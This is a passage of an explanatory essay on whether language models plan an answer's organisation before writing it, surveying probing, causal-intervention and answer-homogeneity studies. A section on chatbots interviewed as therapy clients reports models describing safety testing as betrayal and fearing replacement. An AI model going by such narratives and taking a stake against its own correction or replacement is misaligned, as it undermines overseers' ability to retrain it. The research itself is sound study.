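# Do language models hold a template for an answer before they format it?

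## What an answer template is and what would show that a model holds one

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. When someone asks one of these assistants the same question a few dozen times, the same points tend to come up, often in the same order and under the same kind of headings or bullets. The model may work out an organisation for the answer before it starts writing and then fill it in. It's also possible that the model has no such plan, and the answers are similar only because each word makes the next one likely.

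Researchers have studied the question by sampling many answers, reading models' internal states, and altering those states to see what changes. Most of this work examines individual features rather than whole answers (a rhyme, the animal in a story, the length of a reply), so the terms need careful definition.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the prompt, meaning all the text that precedes the answer, and computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text. The probability of an answer y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

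P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model's raw scores are divided by the temperature before being turned into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. At temperature zero, the procedure always picks the top token, so the same prompt gives the same or nearly the same answer. Repeated answers at that setting are therefore not evidence of a template, and repetition needs explaining only if it persists when tokens are drawn at random.

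Between the prompt and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state; in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 32 layers, the list has 2,560 entries. A layer adds to this list and passes it on. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling:

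new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the numbers at each position separately. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the state at the last layer.

The most important hidden state for this question is the prompt-end state, the one at the last token of the prompt. The model produces the first token of the answer from it, and later tokens can still draw on it through attention. No random sampling has happened yet, so the prompt-end state is the same on every run of the same prompt. Any differences between two answers therefore arise later, but what they have in common may or may not already be present in that state.

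Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it further on instructions and human feedback until it acts as an assistant. The result, a post-trained model, takes its input in a fixed wrapping called the chat template, a set of special tokens that mark off the system instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn. *The Price of Format* (2025) treats this wrapping as a possible cause of sameness in its own right. It compares the full wrapping with a fake one, which keeps the layout but uses meaningless markers, and with a minimal one, which has only plain role names. A chat template is not an answer template, because it contains no points and no order of points.

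### Layout, template and latent template

An invented example separates the things that the word "template" tends to run together. Suppose a model gives these three replies to "Describe yourself":

- Reply A, one paragraph: "I'm an AI model. I can help you write, summarise and fix code. I sometimes get facts wrong, so check anything important."
- Reply B, three bullets: an AI model; helps with writing, summaries and code; sometimes gets facts wrong.
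- Reply C, three bullets: curious about most subjects; prefers plain language; remembers nothing from earlier conversations.

B and C have the same surface format, which is the visible layout of an answer. A and B have different layouts but make the same points in the same order. If the model keeps using that organisation when someone asks again, it is an answer template. A researcher who grouped these answers by counting bullets would put B with C and miss the organisation that A and B share.

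None of this shows whether the model had the organisation of A and B in its internal state before it wrote them. If it did, it held a latent template, which is an answer template represented in the hidden states before the model writes the words that express it. A model might start with no organisation and form one after a sentence, and that would still be a latent template for the rest of the answer.

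### Why the same answer comes back

The boldest explanation is that the model holds a plan, as Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They take the hidden states of a prompt, before the model has generated any of the response, and train a small predictor to infer a property of the response from them, such as its length or the animal that a story will introduce. The property must be one that the first token does not settle. If the predictor does clearly better than chance, they conclude that the model has planned that part of its response. If the model does hold a plan, the hidden states before writing should carry information about which points the answer will make, and altering that information should change those points. If the answer is forced to open with an odd sentence, the usual points should still return, because the later tokens can draw on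 the stored plan.

It is possible to get the same sameness with no plan at all, if every next-word choice is narrow enough. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowness with what they call the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's answers to a prompt, and N is their length in tokens. B, the branching factor, is the number of sides on a fair die whose roll would be as uncertain as the model's next token. In the Llama models that Yang and colleagues tested, post-training cut B by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. If B stayed constant for five tokens, a value of 12 would give about 249,000 possible openings, while 1.2 would give between two and three. B also tends to fall further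 as the answer goes on. With so few likely continuations, a model can arrive at much the same answer each time while building it from scratch.

The narrow-choice account predicts that answers will be more alike in post-trained models than in base models, and that the opening words will have an important effect on what follows. Yang and colleagues found that giving a base model a short prefix in the style of an assistant is enough to make its branching factor drop quickly. They suspect that post-training mostly steers models toward stock openings such as "Sure", which already lead to a narrow range of continuations. Inserting unexpected text widened the range again locally. If this account is complete, forcing a model to begin with an odd opening should often lead to a different answer, because the model has no stored template to bring it back to the original one.

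A low branching factor does not rule out a plan, however, because a model that had settled its points in advance would also have few plausible next words. The measure does not show why there are so few. It also counts tokens rather than points, so a model that made the same three points in different words each time would score high on B while following its template perfectly.

The simplest account is that the prompt alone determines the answer. Every model and every person gives the same answer when asked for the capital of France. "Describe yourself" leaves more open, but a request for "three benefits and two risks" sets most of the answer's organisation, as can system instructions that the user never sees. If this account is right, unrelated models should make the same points, and rewording the question should change the answer more than repeating it does. A text-only baseline, which predicts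 the answer from the prompt's words alone, should also do as well as any predictor with access to hidden states.

That last comparison has been made for one modest property, answer length. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports that answer length can be predicted from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On a set of school maths problems, a predictor given only the prompt's length and word frequencies achieved about half of the improvement over a constant guess that the internal state gave. So a good part of what looked like internal information was available from the wording of the question. The model might work out the other half itself, or a better text-only predictor might have recovered it.

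Merzouk and colleagues also sampled ten new answers to each problem. A typical answer differed in length from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens, and no predictor that uses only the prompt can account for this variation. Because all ten answers started from an identical state, neither the prompt nor a plan completed by the end of the prompt can fully determine length.

The accounts are hard to keep apart because the model computes its state at the end of the prompt from the prompt itself, so in a sense the prompt fixes everything in that state, including any plan. The accounts differ on whether the model derives an organisation for the answer from the prompt and then uses it. Mixtures are also likely. A question may settle some of the points, a stock opening may bring in others, and a plan may govern only the next sentence or two.

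### Recurrence, decodability and causal use

Evidence on these accounts comes in three grades. The weakest is recurrence, where the same points come back when someone asks again. The next is decodability, where a researcher can predict the coming points from the model's hidden states. The strongest is causal use, where changing the hidden state changes the points. Barez and colleagues describe interpretability research as a whole as a similar spectrum, from correlation to cause. Evidence of one grade is not enough to infer the next.

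Recurring structure in a model's answers does not imply that the model has a readable plan, because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models can behave identically while computing their answers in radically different ways. One might look up a stored outline, while the other picks each next word from a few likely ones. A template that never varies is even harder to study by reading hidden states. If the model makes the same three points every time, a constant guess is always right, so a predictor trained on hidden states cannot do better.

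The usual tool for decodability is the probe, a small predictor trained on pairs of hidden states and labels. In its simplest form it computes

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers learned from the examples, and g turns the result into a category or a quantity. A probe with enough capacity can fit almost anything, so careful studies also train one on random labels and report the difference in accuracy, which they call selectivity. Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. It may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with the property of interest.

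A probe can pick up something as trivial as the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing through puzzles with several candidate answers, and kept the runs that ended correctly. They probed the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time and the final answer 22% of the time, where chance was 19%. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion and 86% one token before.

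Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. When they switched to Qwen3-8B, a different set of questions and a different probe all at once, the final answer was much more readable than the next candidate, but they could not tell why. Their work is a reason for caution about what a probe measures, but it does not establish that models settle nothing early. They add that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

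Experiments that remove decodable information show that models do not always use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies tiny two-layer models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but erasing the part of the state the probes relied on had almost no effect on performance. Blocking a single attention link, which carried the identity of the bracket at the top of the stack, wrecked performance. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, got a less stark result with a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Intervening on the components that aligned best with the probe flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. When the choice of components took into account how active they were, intervening flipped it in 17.6%.

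*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer states changed the count, although probes found little count information in them. So neither a weak nor a strong probe result is enough to show whether a model uses the information to produce its answer.

Researchers commonly test for causal use in two ways. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state with the corresponding one from another run and check whether the output becomes more like that run's output. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Both methods can mislead. A steering direction may disturb several things at once and produce the expected change through one that the researcher didn't intend to alter. When removing information has no effect, the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

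*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read from a model's internal state from information that the model uses. A position in the text holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the future word there much better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if swapping the state at that position redirects what the model writes. Dong and colleagues count planning-compatible representations as planning, but say it remains to be shown whether these representations influence what the model writes.

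### The definition of latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think that successful probing sets the bar too low. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on makes its future tokens easy to predict from its hidden states, and nobody would want to call that planning. They also have a more direct reply to Dong and colleagues: in the animal-story task, swapping the prompt-end state seldom produced the other story's animal. Their own definition has two parts. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept t that meets both conditions:

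1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at some position n + k, with k greater than 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, that is, words leading up to t that make it fit.

The requirement that k exceed 1 excludes the very next token, which every model has to represent in some form. The backward condition is harder to meet, because the representation of a coming word must also shape the words before it. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is", both conditions hold. The model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin may well be active at "Texas" and cause "Austin" to appear, but the model would have written "is" anyway, so this is forward planning alone. Hanna and Ameisen found both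 forward and backward planning in small grammatical tasks, but little backward planning over longer stretches.

The definition needs some adjustment to apply to whole answers, because t is a single token or concept, while an answer template is several points in an order. Evidence for a latent template in the strong sense would have to show that one internal state governs more than one later point, and that changing that state can change the order of those points as well as their content.

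The backward condition also applies to some answers more than others. If Reply A had opened with "I'm useful for some things and unreliable for others", that sentence would have set up the later points, and one could ask whether a representation of those points produced it. The bullets in Reply B need almost no such setup. A model could therefore hold a complete latent template for a bulleted answer, use it to produce every point in turn, and still show almost no backward planning.

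## What recurs when a model answers the same question many times

The most direct way to look for an answer template is to send a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Each run starts a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and uses a temperature high enough for the answers to differ. The average similarity score across all pairs of answers (1,225 pairs for fifty answers) measures how much the model repeats itself on that prompt.

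How much recurs across a model's answers depends heavily on how similarity is scored. Two answers may share sentence patterns but discuss different things, make the same points in different words, or cover the same topics in the same order but disagree about each one. An answer template consists of points in an order, which most scores in use don't measure.

### Recurring sentence patterns

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, tagged every word in a collection of generated texts with its part of speech (determiner, adjective, noun and so on). They then searched for sequences of four to eight tags that occurred at least a chosen number of times in the collection, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the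 same seven-tag template, although the only word they share is "a".

When about eight models of that period summarised film reviews, on average 95% of their summaries contained at least one template of six tags, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Changing the sampling settings hardly mattered for one model, OLMo-7B, whose rate stayed between about 96% and 98% at every temperature and cut-off that Shaib and colleagues tried. The gap between models and people depends on the genre, though. In reviews of medical evidence, where much of the phrasing is conventional, 83% of the human texts also contained a template.

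OLMo's developers published its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could check where the model's templates came from. About three-quarters of the templates were among the most common tag sequences in a sample of the pre-training text, compared with roughly a third of the other sequences they checked. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training, the model could already predict text that fitted a template much more easily than other text. The researchers conclude that most templates come from pre-training and that later tuning doesn't overwrite them.

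A syntactic template is much too short to be an answer template, but its origin shows that a pattern can recur without any plan for the particular answer. A phrase pattern can appear in thousands of summaries simply because it was frequent in the training text.

### Whole answers compared by meaning

Most later studies compare whole answers with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual score for two answers with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

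similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have almost nothing in common.

The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They took 26,070 open-ended requests from logs of real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. The requests include writing a metaphor about time, inventing a motto and describing a phone case. They excluded greetings and questions about the model itself, such as "Are you an AI?", so the results do not directly cover prompts like "Describe yourself". Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0, with top-p set to 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens.

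Jiang and colleagues found that in 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

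They also asked people how many reasonable answers each request allowed. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. If the prompt alone fixed the answers, the difference between the two groups would probably be larger. But people often disagreed about how open a request was, so the grouping is rough.

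### How high is 0.8?

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe this only as a reference for the scale, since such answers don't even share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, look for a stricter comparison. They took answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. They did this once by having a language model label each answer's main idea and once by clustering the embeddings.

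Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. So two answers can score above 0.8 without sharing their main idea. The pairs in the min-p test did so two to three times as often, so there is still a real effect. But Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a high score alone doesn't show that a model keeps making the same point.

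Counting ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from Jiang's 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river, and the next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5%. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed an effective number of images, which works like the branching factor but counts ideas instead of tokens. It was 1.86 for answers with a single metaphor, so those answers varied less than if two images had been equally common.

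One point recurs strongly here, but time is a favourable case, because individual models varied less on it than on any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river. The image is ancient, and people might well choose it most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

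### Rewording the question

To test whether the similarity between answers depends on a prompt's exact wording, Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 of their requests in five wordings each and had 42 models answer every wording 20 times. The mean similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

The drop of 0.04 implies that most of the measured similarity follows the meaning of the request and not its particular words. The stricter comparison gives a sense of the drop's size. If answers with different ideas already score 0.70 to 0.72, answers to identically worded requests score only 0.10 to 0.12 higher, and rewording removes between a third and two-fifths of that margin. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different sets of requests, and one reports means while the other reports medians. It suggests that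 paraphrasing a request doesn't change the topic of the answers but has a moderate effect on whatever else they share.

The result rules out a crude version of the narrow-choice account, in which a specific string of words triggers a specific memorised reply. It is compatible with versions of all three accounts in which the plan, the narrow choices or the limits on the answer follow from the meaning of the request.

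Prompts that ask for something unusual change the answers more. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and pick another. The most common idea then fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly, so it isn't clear that the models produced a wider range of ideas.

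### Meaning and form rated separately

Embedding similarity combines everything two answers have in common into one number, so it is poor at separating an answer template from a surface format. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had people rate meaning and form separately. Eight annotators compared 90 pairs of answers from Jiang's collection, with three annotators rating each pair. They first rated overall similarity, and a day later they rated similarity of meaning (what the answers say) and similarity of form (how they are written and laid out). All three scales ran from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical).

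In one pair, both answers respond to a request for an example of a linear graph, a mathematical term for points joined in a single line. The first answer is long, with headings, bullets and formulas. It gives an example with four points, then covers properties, applications and related kinds of graph. The second has a few short paragraphs, one list and an example with five points. It also includes the false statement that every point has two connections, although the two end points in its example have one each.

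The embedding similarity of this pair is 0.852, well above Jiang and colleagues' threshold for strong repetition. The annotators gave it 3 for meaning, 1 (the lowest possible score) for form and 2 overall. They therefore considered the two answers as different in form as answers to this question could be, and only somewhat similar in content. All three annotators gave 1 for form, but their scores for meaning were 4, 3 and 2.

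The two answers open with the same sequence, though their layouts look nothing alike. Both begin with a definition, give an example, draw it as a line and then describe how many connections the points have. The long answer then adds several more sections. Neither the embedding nor the ratings, including the 3 for meaning, capture this shared opening.

Over all 90 pairs, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and 0.140 with the form ratings, which was not statistically significant. A score that matches the answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly with the meaning ratings, at 0.606. For each sentence in one answer, it finds the most similar sentence in the other. It averages these similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. The score ignores sentence order, so it can only detect shared points.

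People's overall impressions of similarity depended mainly on meaning, but form had a separate effect. Qiu and colleagues edited three pairs of answers with dissimilar content so that both answers in each pair had headings, bullets, bold type and stock phrases at the start and end. People rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary low-similarity pairs, but at least as similar overall. Three pairs are very few, but the result suggests that a familiar layout may account for part of the casual impression that a chatbot "always gives the same answer".

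Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models, mostly small open ones, on 279 requests after removing any instructions about style or format. The table gives some of their average distances, where a larger number means the answers are less alike. For the last four measures, the number is the share of pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't.

| Measure | Same model, same request | Different models, same request | Random pairs |
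|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Use of lists | 7% | 16% | 37% |
| Use of headings | 8% | 40% | 51% |
| Stock opening, such as "Sure!" | 7% | 32% | 36% |
| Stock closing, such as an offer of more help | 10% | 30% | 33% |

A single model is consistent in both content and layout. Different models give answers with fairly similar content, but their headings and stock phrases differ almost as much as in random pairs. Since the models received the same request with no formatting instructions, one model's repeated use of headings and another's lack of them must be habits of the individual models. The shared content is harder to interpret because it could come from the request, similar training data or similar plans.

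The pattern also changes over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare three years of models and found that their answers had become less diverse. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend in 15 open models from 2024 to 2026, with the embedding distance between different models shrinking by 10.0%. But the distance measured sentence by sentence grew by 9.6%, which means the models became more alike in general subject matter but less alike in their specific statements. Within single models, answers mostly became more alike, as shown by 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

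### The same questions in the same order

*QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring an answer template. It uses an idea from linguistics called questions under discussion, which treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions. An obituary of a chemist and one of a singer may share little content, yet both may answer "How did this person become known?" and then "What did others think of them?". Two texts that answer the same questions in the same order are organised the same way, even if all the answers differ.

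Their method, QUDsim, compares two texts in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, divides each text into segments that each cover one topic.
2. It rewrites each segment without names, places and other details.
3. It writes one or two general questions that the segment answers.
4. For each question from the first text, it finds all the sentences in the second text that help to answer it, and then does the same in the other direction.
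5. A formula scores every pair of segments, and pairs that score above a threshold in both directions count as aligned.

The score from segment i of the first text to segment j of the second is

sim(i → j) = average over the questions q of segment i of (answers to q that lie in segment j) / (all answers to q in the second text)

Suppose segment i in the first text has two questions. Four sentences in the second text answer the first question, three of them in segment j, and two sentences answer the second question, both in segment j. The score is then the average of 0.75 and 1, or 0.875. QUDsim takes the harmonic mean of this score and the score in the other direction. If the other score is 0.5, the result is about 0.64. The harmonic mean stays low unless both scores are high, so a segment that only touches on another's question doesn't count as a match. Namuduri and colleagues use the term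 "discourse template" for a run of aligned segments that follow one another in both texts.

They applied the method to 100 obituaries, short stories and blog posts, 90 written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 10 by people. Some prompts came in near-identical pairs that forced the content to change. In one pair, the head of NASA has to tell the new president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat (in one prompt) or the centre of the solar system (in the other).

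Gemini's stories for these two prompts had almost the same plot. An official briefs a leader about a secret, explains why the public must not know, and reflects on the burden of keeping it. GPT-4o's story for the flat-Earth prompt had this plot too. A person who answered that prompt wrote a series of recollections instead, so the prompt did not require the structure the models shared. This is the clearest example so far of an answer template in the sense used here, because the structure recurred when the subject changed.

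The overlap is less striking across the whole collection. When two different models answered the same prompt, they shared an average of 0.80 to 1.20 runs of two aligned segments, depending on the models, and 0.27 runs of three. Pairs of a model and a person shared 0.30 to 0.90 runs of two and at most 0.10 runs of three. The ranges for runs of two overlap because Claude matched the human texts slightly more often than it matched Gemini. Only the runs of three separate the models from people, and those are rare even between models. In obituaries of different people, the models also reused their structures more than human writers did.

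These figures are provisional. There were only ten human texts, and they were more than twice as long as the models' texts. QUDsim also agrees only moderately with trained annotators. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false alignments, was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Embeddings (0.29) and a smaller language model asked to judge structural similarity (0.36) scored even lower. The annotators agreed with each other on only about half of the relevant segments, which suggests that the organisation of a text is partly a matter of judgement.

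Namuduri and colleagues also compared texts in pairs, across models or across prompts. Nobody has yet published a QUDsim analysis of dozens of answers from one model to the same question, which is the test the definition of an answer template requires.

### Why more samples would not reveal a plan

Even a perfect measure of which points recur, and in what order, would not show whether a model holds a template for an answer before formatting it. Suppose a model compares time to a river in eight answers out of ten. Two mechanisms could produce that rate. The model's state at the end of the prompt may already represent the river as the leading candidate, and the model may use that representation to write the whole sentence. Or the model may write "Time is a" because metaphors about time usually start that way, and only then compute a probability of 0.8 for "river".

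The same holds for answers of any length. A model with a stored plan z computes each next-token probability from the plan, the prompt x and the text written so far:

P(next token) = g(z, x, text so far)

The model has to compute the plan from the prompt, so z = f(x) for some function f. A second model could have no stored plan and compute its probabilities afresh at every step with another function, h(x, text so far). h could give exactly the same values as g for every prompt and partial answer. The two models would then assign the same probability to every possible answer, and no score applied to their samples could distinguish them.

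Repeated sampling can show that a plan leaves some choices open. If a model's answers to the same prompt use a river on some runs and a thief on others, the model's state at the end of the prompt can't have fixed that choice, just as it can't fix an answer's exact length. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish the mechanism behind the repetition. Collecting more answers would only give a more precise estimate of how likely each one is.

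## Recurring themes in models' descriptions of themselves

Jiang and colleagues left questions about the model itself out of their test of repetition, but "Describe yourself" is a good prompt for finding an answer template. A few facts limit the answer, such as that the model is a program that learned from text, but they leave open which points it mentions, in what order, and whether it presents its training as a technical process or a hard childhood.

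### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbots as if they were psychotherapy clients, asking, for example, what stood out about their earliest "days" and what their inner critic said. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini produced similar autobiographies, in which the first training on text was a chaotic childhood, later training was punishment, and safety testing was betrayal, though no prompt had described training in these terms. Gemini, for instance, compared training on human feedback to having strict parents.

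The July 2026 version of the study adds 525 sessions, with 7,600 coded records, to test what the themes depend on. These sessions used five versions of the three products, with memory switched off. The team coded each answer for eleven themes without seeing which condition it came from. The themes included training, shame, limits, pressure from evaluation, being replaceable, and worth that depends on usefulness. A session's score adds up the themes found in each of its answers but ignores their order, so it can show that points recur but not that a whole answer template does.

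The table gives the main comparisons. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and a positive value means more themes in the condition on the left.

| Condition | Compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous conversation | A new chat for every question | 0.13 | −0.15 to 0.41 |
| Therapy session | Interview for a profile or memoir | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
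| Therapist contradicts the story | No interruption | 0.29 | −0.27 to 0.85 |
| Model told to disregard its earlier self-descriptions | No interruption | −0.39 | −0.95 to 0.17 |
| Training vocabulary banned | Ordinary therapy session | −1.05 | −1.65 to −0.46 |
| Third person, no emotional language | Ordinary therapy session | −0.07 | −0.63 to 0.48 |
| Performance review | Ordinary therapy session | 0.41 | −0.15 to 0.97 |
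| Neutral interviewer | Warm therapist | −1.62 | −2.26 to −0.98 |

Putting every question in a new chat made little difference to the average score, so the themes don't come only from a model continuing a story it began earlier in the chat. Chat history may still have some effect, because the interval allows for an effect of 0.4, and a separate test could rule out differences of 0.5 or more but not of 0.3. The effect also varied between products in both size and direction, which the average hides.

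The important finding is that the themes were present from the first answers, which averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions. Khadangi and colleagues emphasise that the two averages were equal, but this is uninformative because no session has any history at its first question. Over the following questions, the themes became slightly more common in continuous conversations and slightly less common in new chats.

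The last question asked which themes the model noticed repeating in "the earlier conversation". In the new-chat condition there was no earlier conversation, only a role description and a single question, but the answers still contained 75% as many themes as those from continuous sessions.

In the contradiction test, the therapist stopped after the fifth question and gave a "corrected summary" stating that the client felt no shame or fear, did not see its constraints as punishment and did not expect to be replaced. The themes did not detectably decrease, although the interval is consistent with anything from a small drop to a large rise. Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction named several of the themes it was meant to deny, which may have kept them active.

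The vocabulary ban covered words such as "training", "dataset" and "developers". Explicit mentions of training fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers. Paraphrased mentions rose from 22.3% to 29.1% and shame from 42.3% to 44.0%, but neither change was significant. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that models still express the content when they can't use its usual words. But their prompt told the models to translate such ideas into everyday language, so the paraphrases may only show that the models followed instructions. The total score also fell by a full standard deviation, so the ban removed more than a few technical terms.

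In the performance review, an evaluator replaced the therapist. The themes were at least as common in the sample as they were with the therapist, though only Grok showed a clear increase (g = 1.60), so the themes evidently can appear without a therapist. But the review prompt included instructions to focus on the failures the models worried about and how they handled pressure, and it kept the therapy questions about a recurring fear and a time the model "failed".

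In most of the experiments, the questions themselves may have prompted some of the themes. The question that produced the most themes, 4.5 per answer, was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?", which already mentions evaluation. A human apprentice asked these questions might well mention mistakes, caution and the need to be useful. Khadangi and colleagues had no human participants and left assigning the models other identities to future work. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell how many of the themes come from the questions rather than the models.

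### Themes and register

Khadangi and colleagues' main conclusion is that an answer's themes are separate from its register, or manner of expression. An answer can express shame about the model's limits or describe the same limits as a matter of policy. To test this, they kept the questions fixed and varied the interviewer's stance, then gave each model the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

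The models' average score on the anxiety questionnaire was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with a therapist who had the model restate each answer in a more balanced way. Both scores would count as moderate anxiety in people. The average was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and zero with a "boundary" interviewer, who invited the model to say if talk of feelings would be misleading. The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference.

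The interview answers changed too. With the warm therapist, an average answer contained 1.78 emotional themes and 1.99 technical ones, such as training and limits. The averages were 0.40 and 2.54 with the neutral interviewer, and 0.27 and 2.74 with the boundary interviewer. The boundary interviewer asked models to describe their "functional constraints" and how they were designed to behave, so many technical themes are expected there. The neutral interviewer didn't ask for this, so those answers are better evidence that models readily bring up technical themes.

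Content and register overlap in the emotional group, because its themes of being replaceable, pressure from evaluation and worth that depends on usefulness are also points an answer makes. Changing the therapist's stance therefore changed some of the content along with the register. Register is also different from layout, which Khadangi and colleagues didn't measure. A confession and a policy statement can both be written as plain paragraphs or as bullets.

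Claude refused the role of client. It answered that it had no feelings, would not treat the questionnaires as measures of its inner experience, and redirected concern to the user. Because Claude took part only in the preliminary interviews, there are no figures for how often it refused or how similar its refusals were. Still, its behaviour shows that a therapy prompt doesn't produce the same story from every model.

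Khadangi and colleagues think a stable tendency within each model best explains their results. They call the recurring set of themes an "alignment conflict schema", by which they mean a pattern in what models write under certain conditions. They explicitly make no claim about a localised internal representation.

### When the prompt contains the adjectives

A much shorter answer makes it easier to see how much of a self-description the prompt can supply. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to describe "any current state" in exactly five adjectives. They first told the models to create a "self-referential feedback loop", focus on "any focus itself", keep to the present state and remain disciplined. In the control conditions, the models instead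 wrote about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness, or received no preparation.

Berg and colleagues turned each set of adjectives into an embedding and measured the average similarity between sets within each condition. It was 0.657 after the instruction to focus on focus, 0.628 after the Roman Empire task, 0.587 after the consciousness task and 0.603 with no preparation. They suggest that models trained by different companies may be settling into a shared internal state, which they call an attractor.

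A simpler explanation may be that the models drew many of their adjectives from the prompt. Berg and colleagues print a representative set for each model, 35 adjectives in all. Fourteen repeat a word from the instructions in some form ("present", "disciplined", "focused", "self-referential" or "looping"). Another ten are "recursive", "concentrated" or "attentive", near-synonyms of the loop and the focus that the prompt asked for.

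The Roman Empire prompt asked for "an informative text" on history and told the models to focus and remain disciplined. Of the 35 adjectives printed for that condition, 17 are "informative", "historical", "focused" or "disciplined". These two conditions echo the prompt most and have the highest similarity.

The difference of 0.029 between them is small, and its statistical significance is overstated because the 9,591 pairs behind the figure of 0.657 aren't independent. They come from only 139 sets of adjectives, so each set appears in 138 pairs. Some pairs also compare two sets from the same model, which would resemble each other even without any convergence between companies. The result may still reflect something beyond copying, but this test can't distinguish that from copying.

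### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires designed for people. They sent each item in a separate request and asked for a single number in return. Earlier answers therefore couldn't influence later ones, and because the models wrote no prose, one stock phrase couldn't lead to another.

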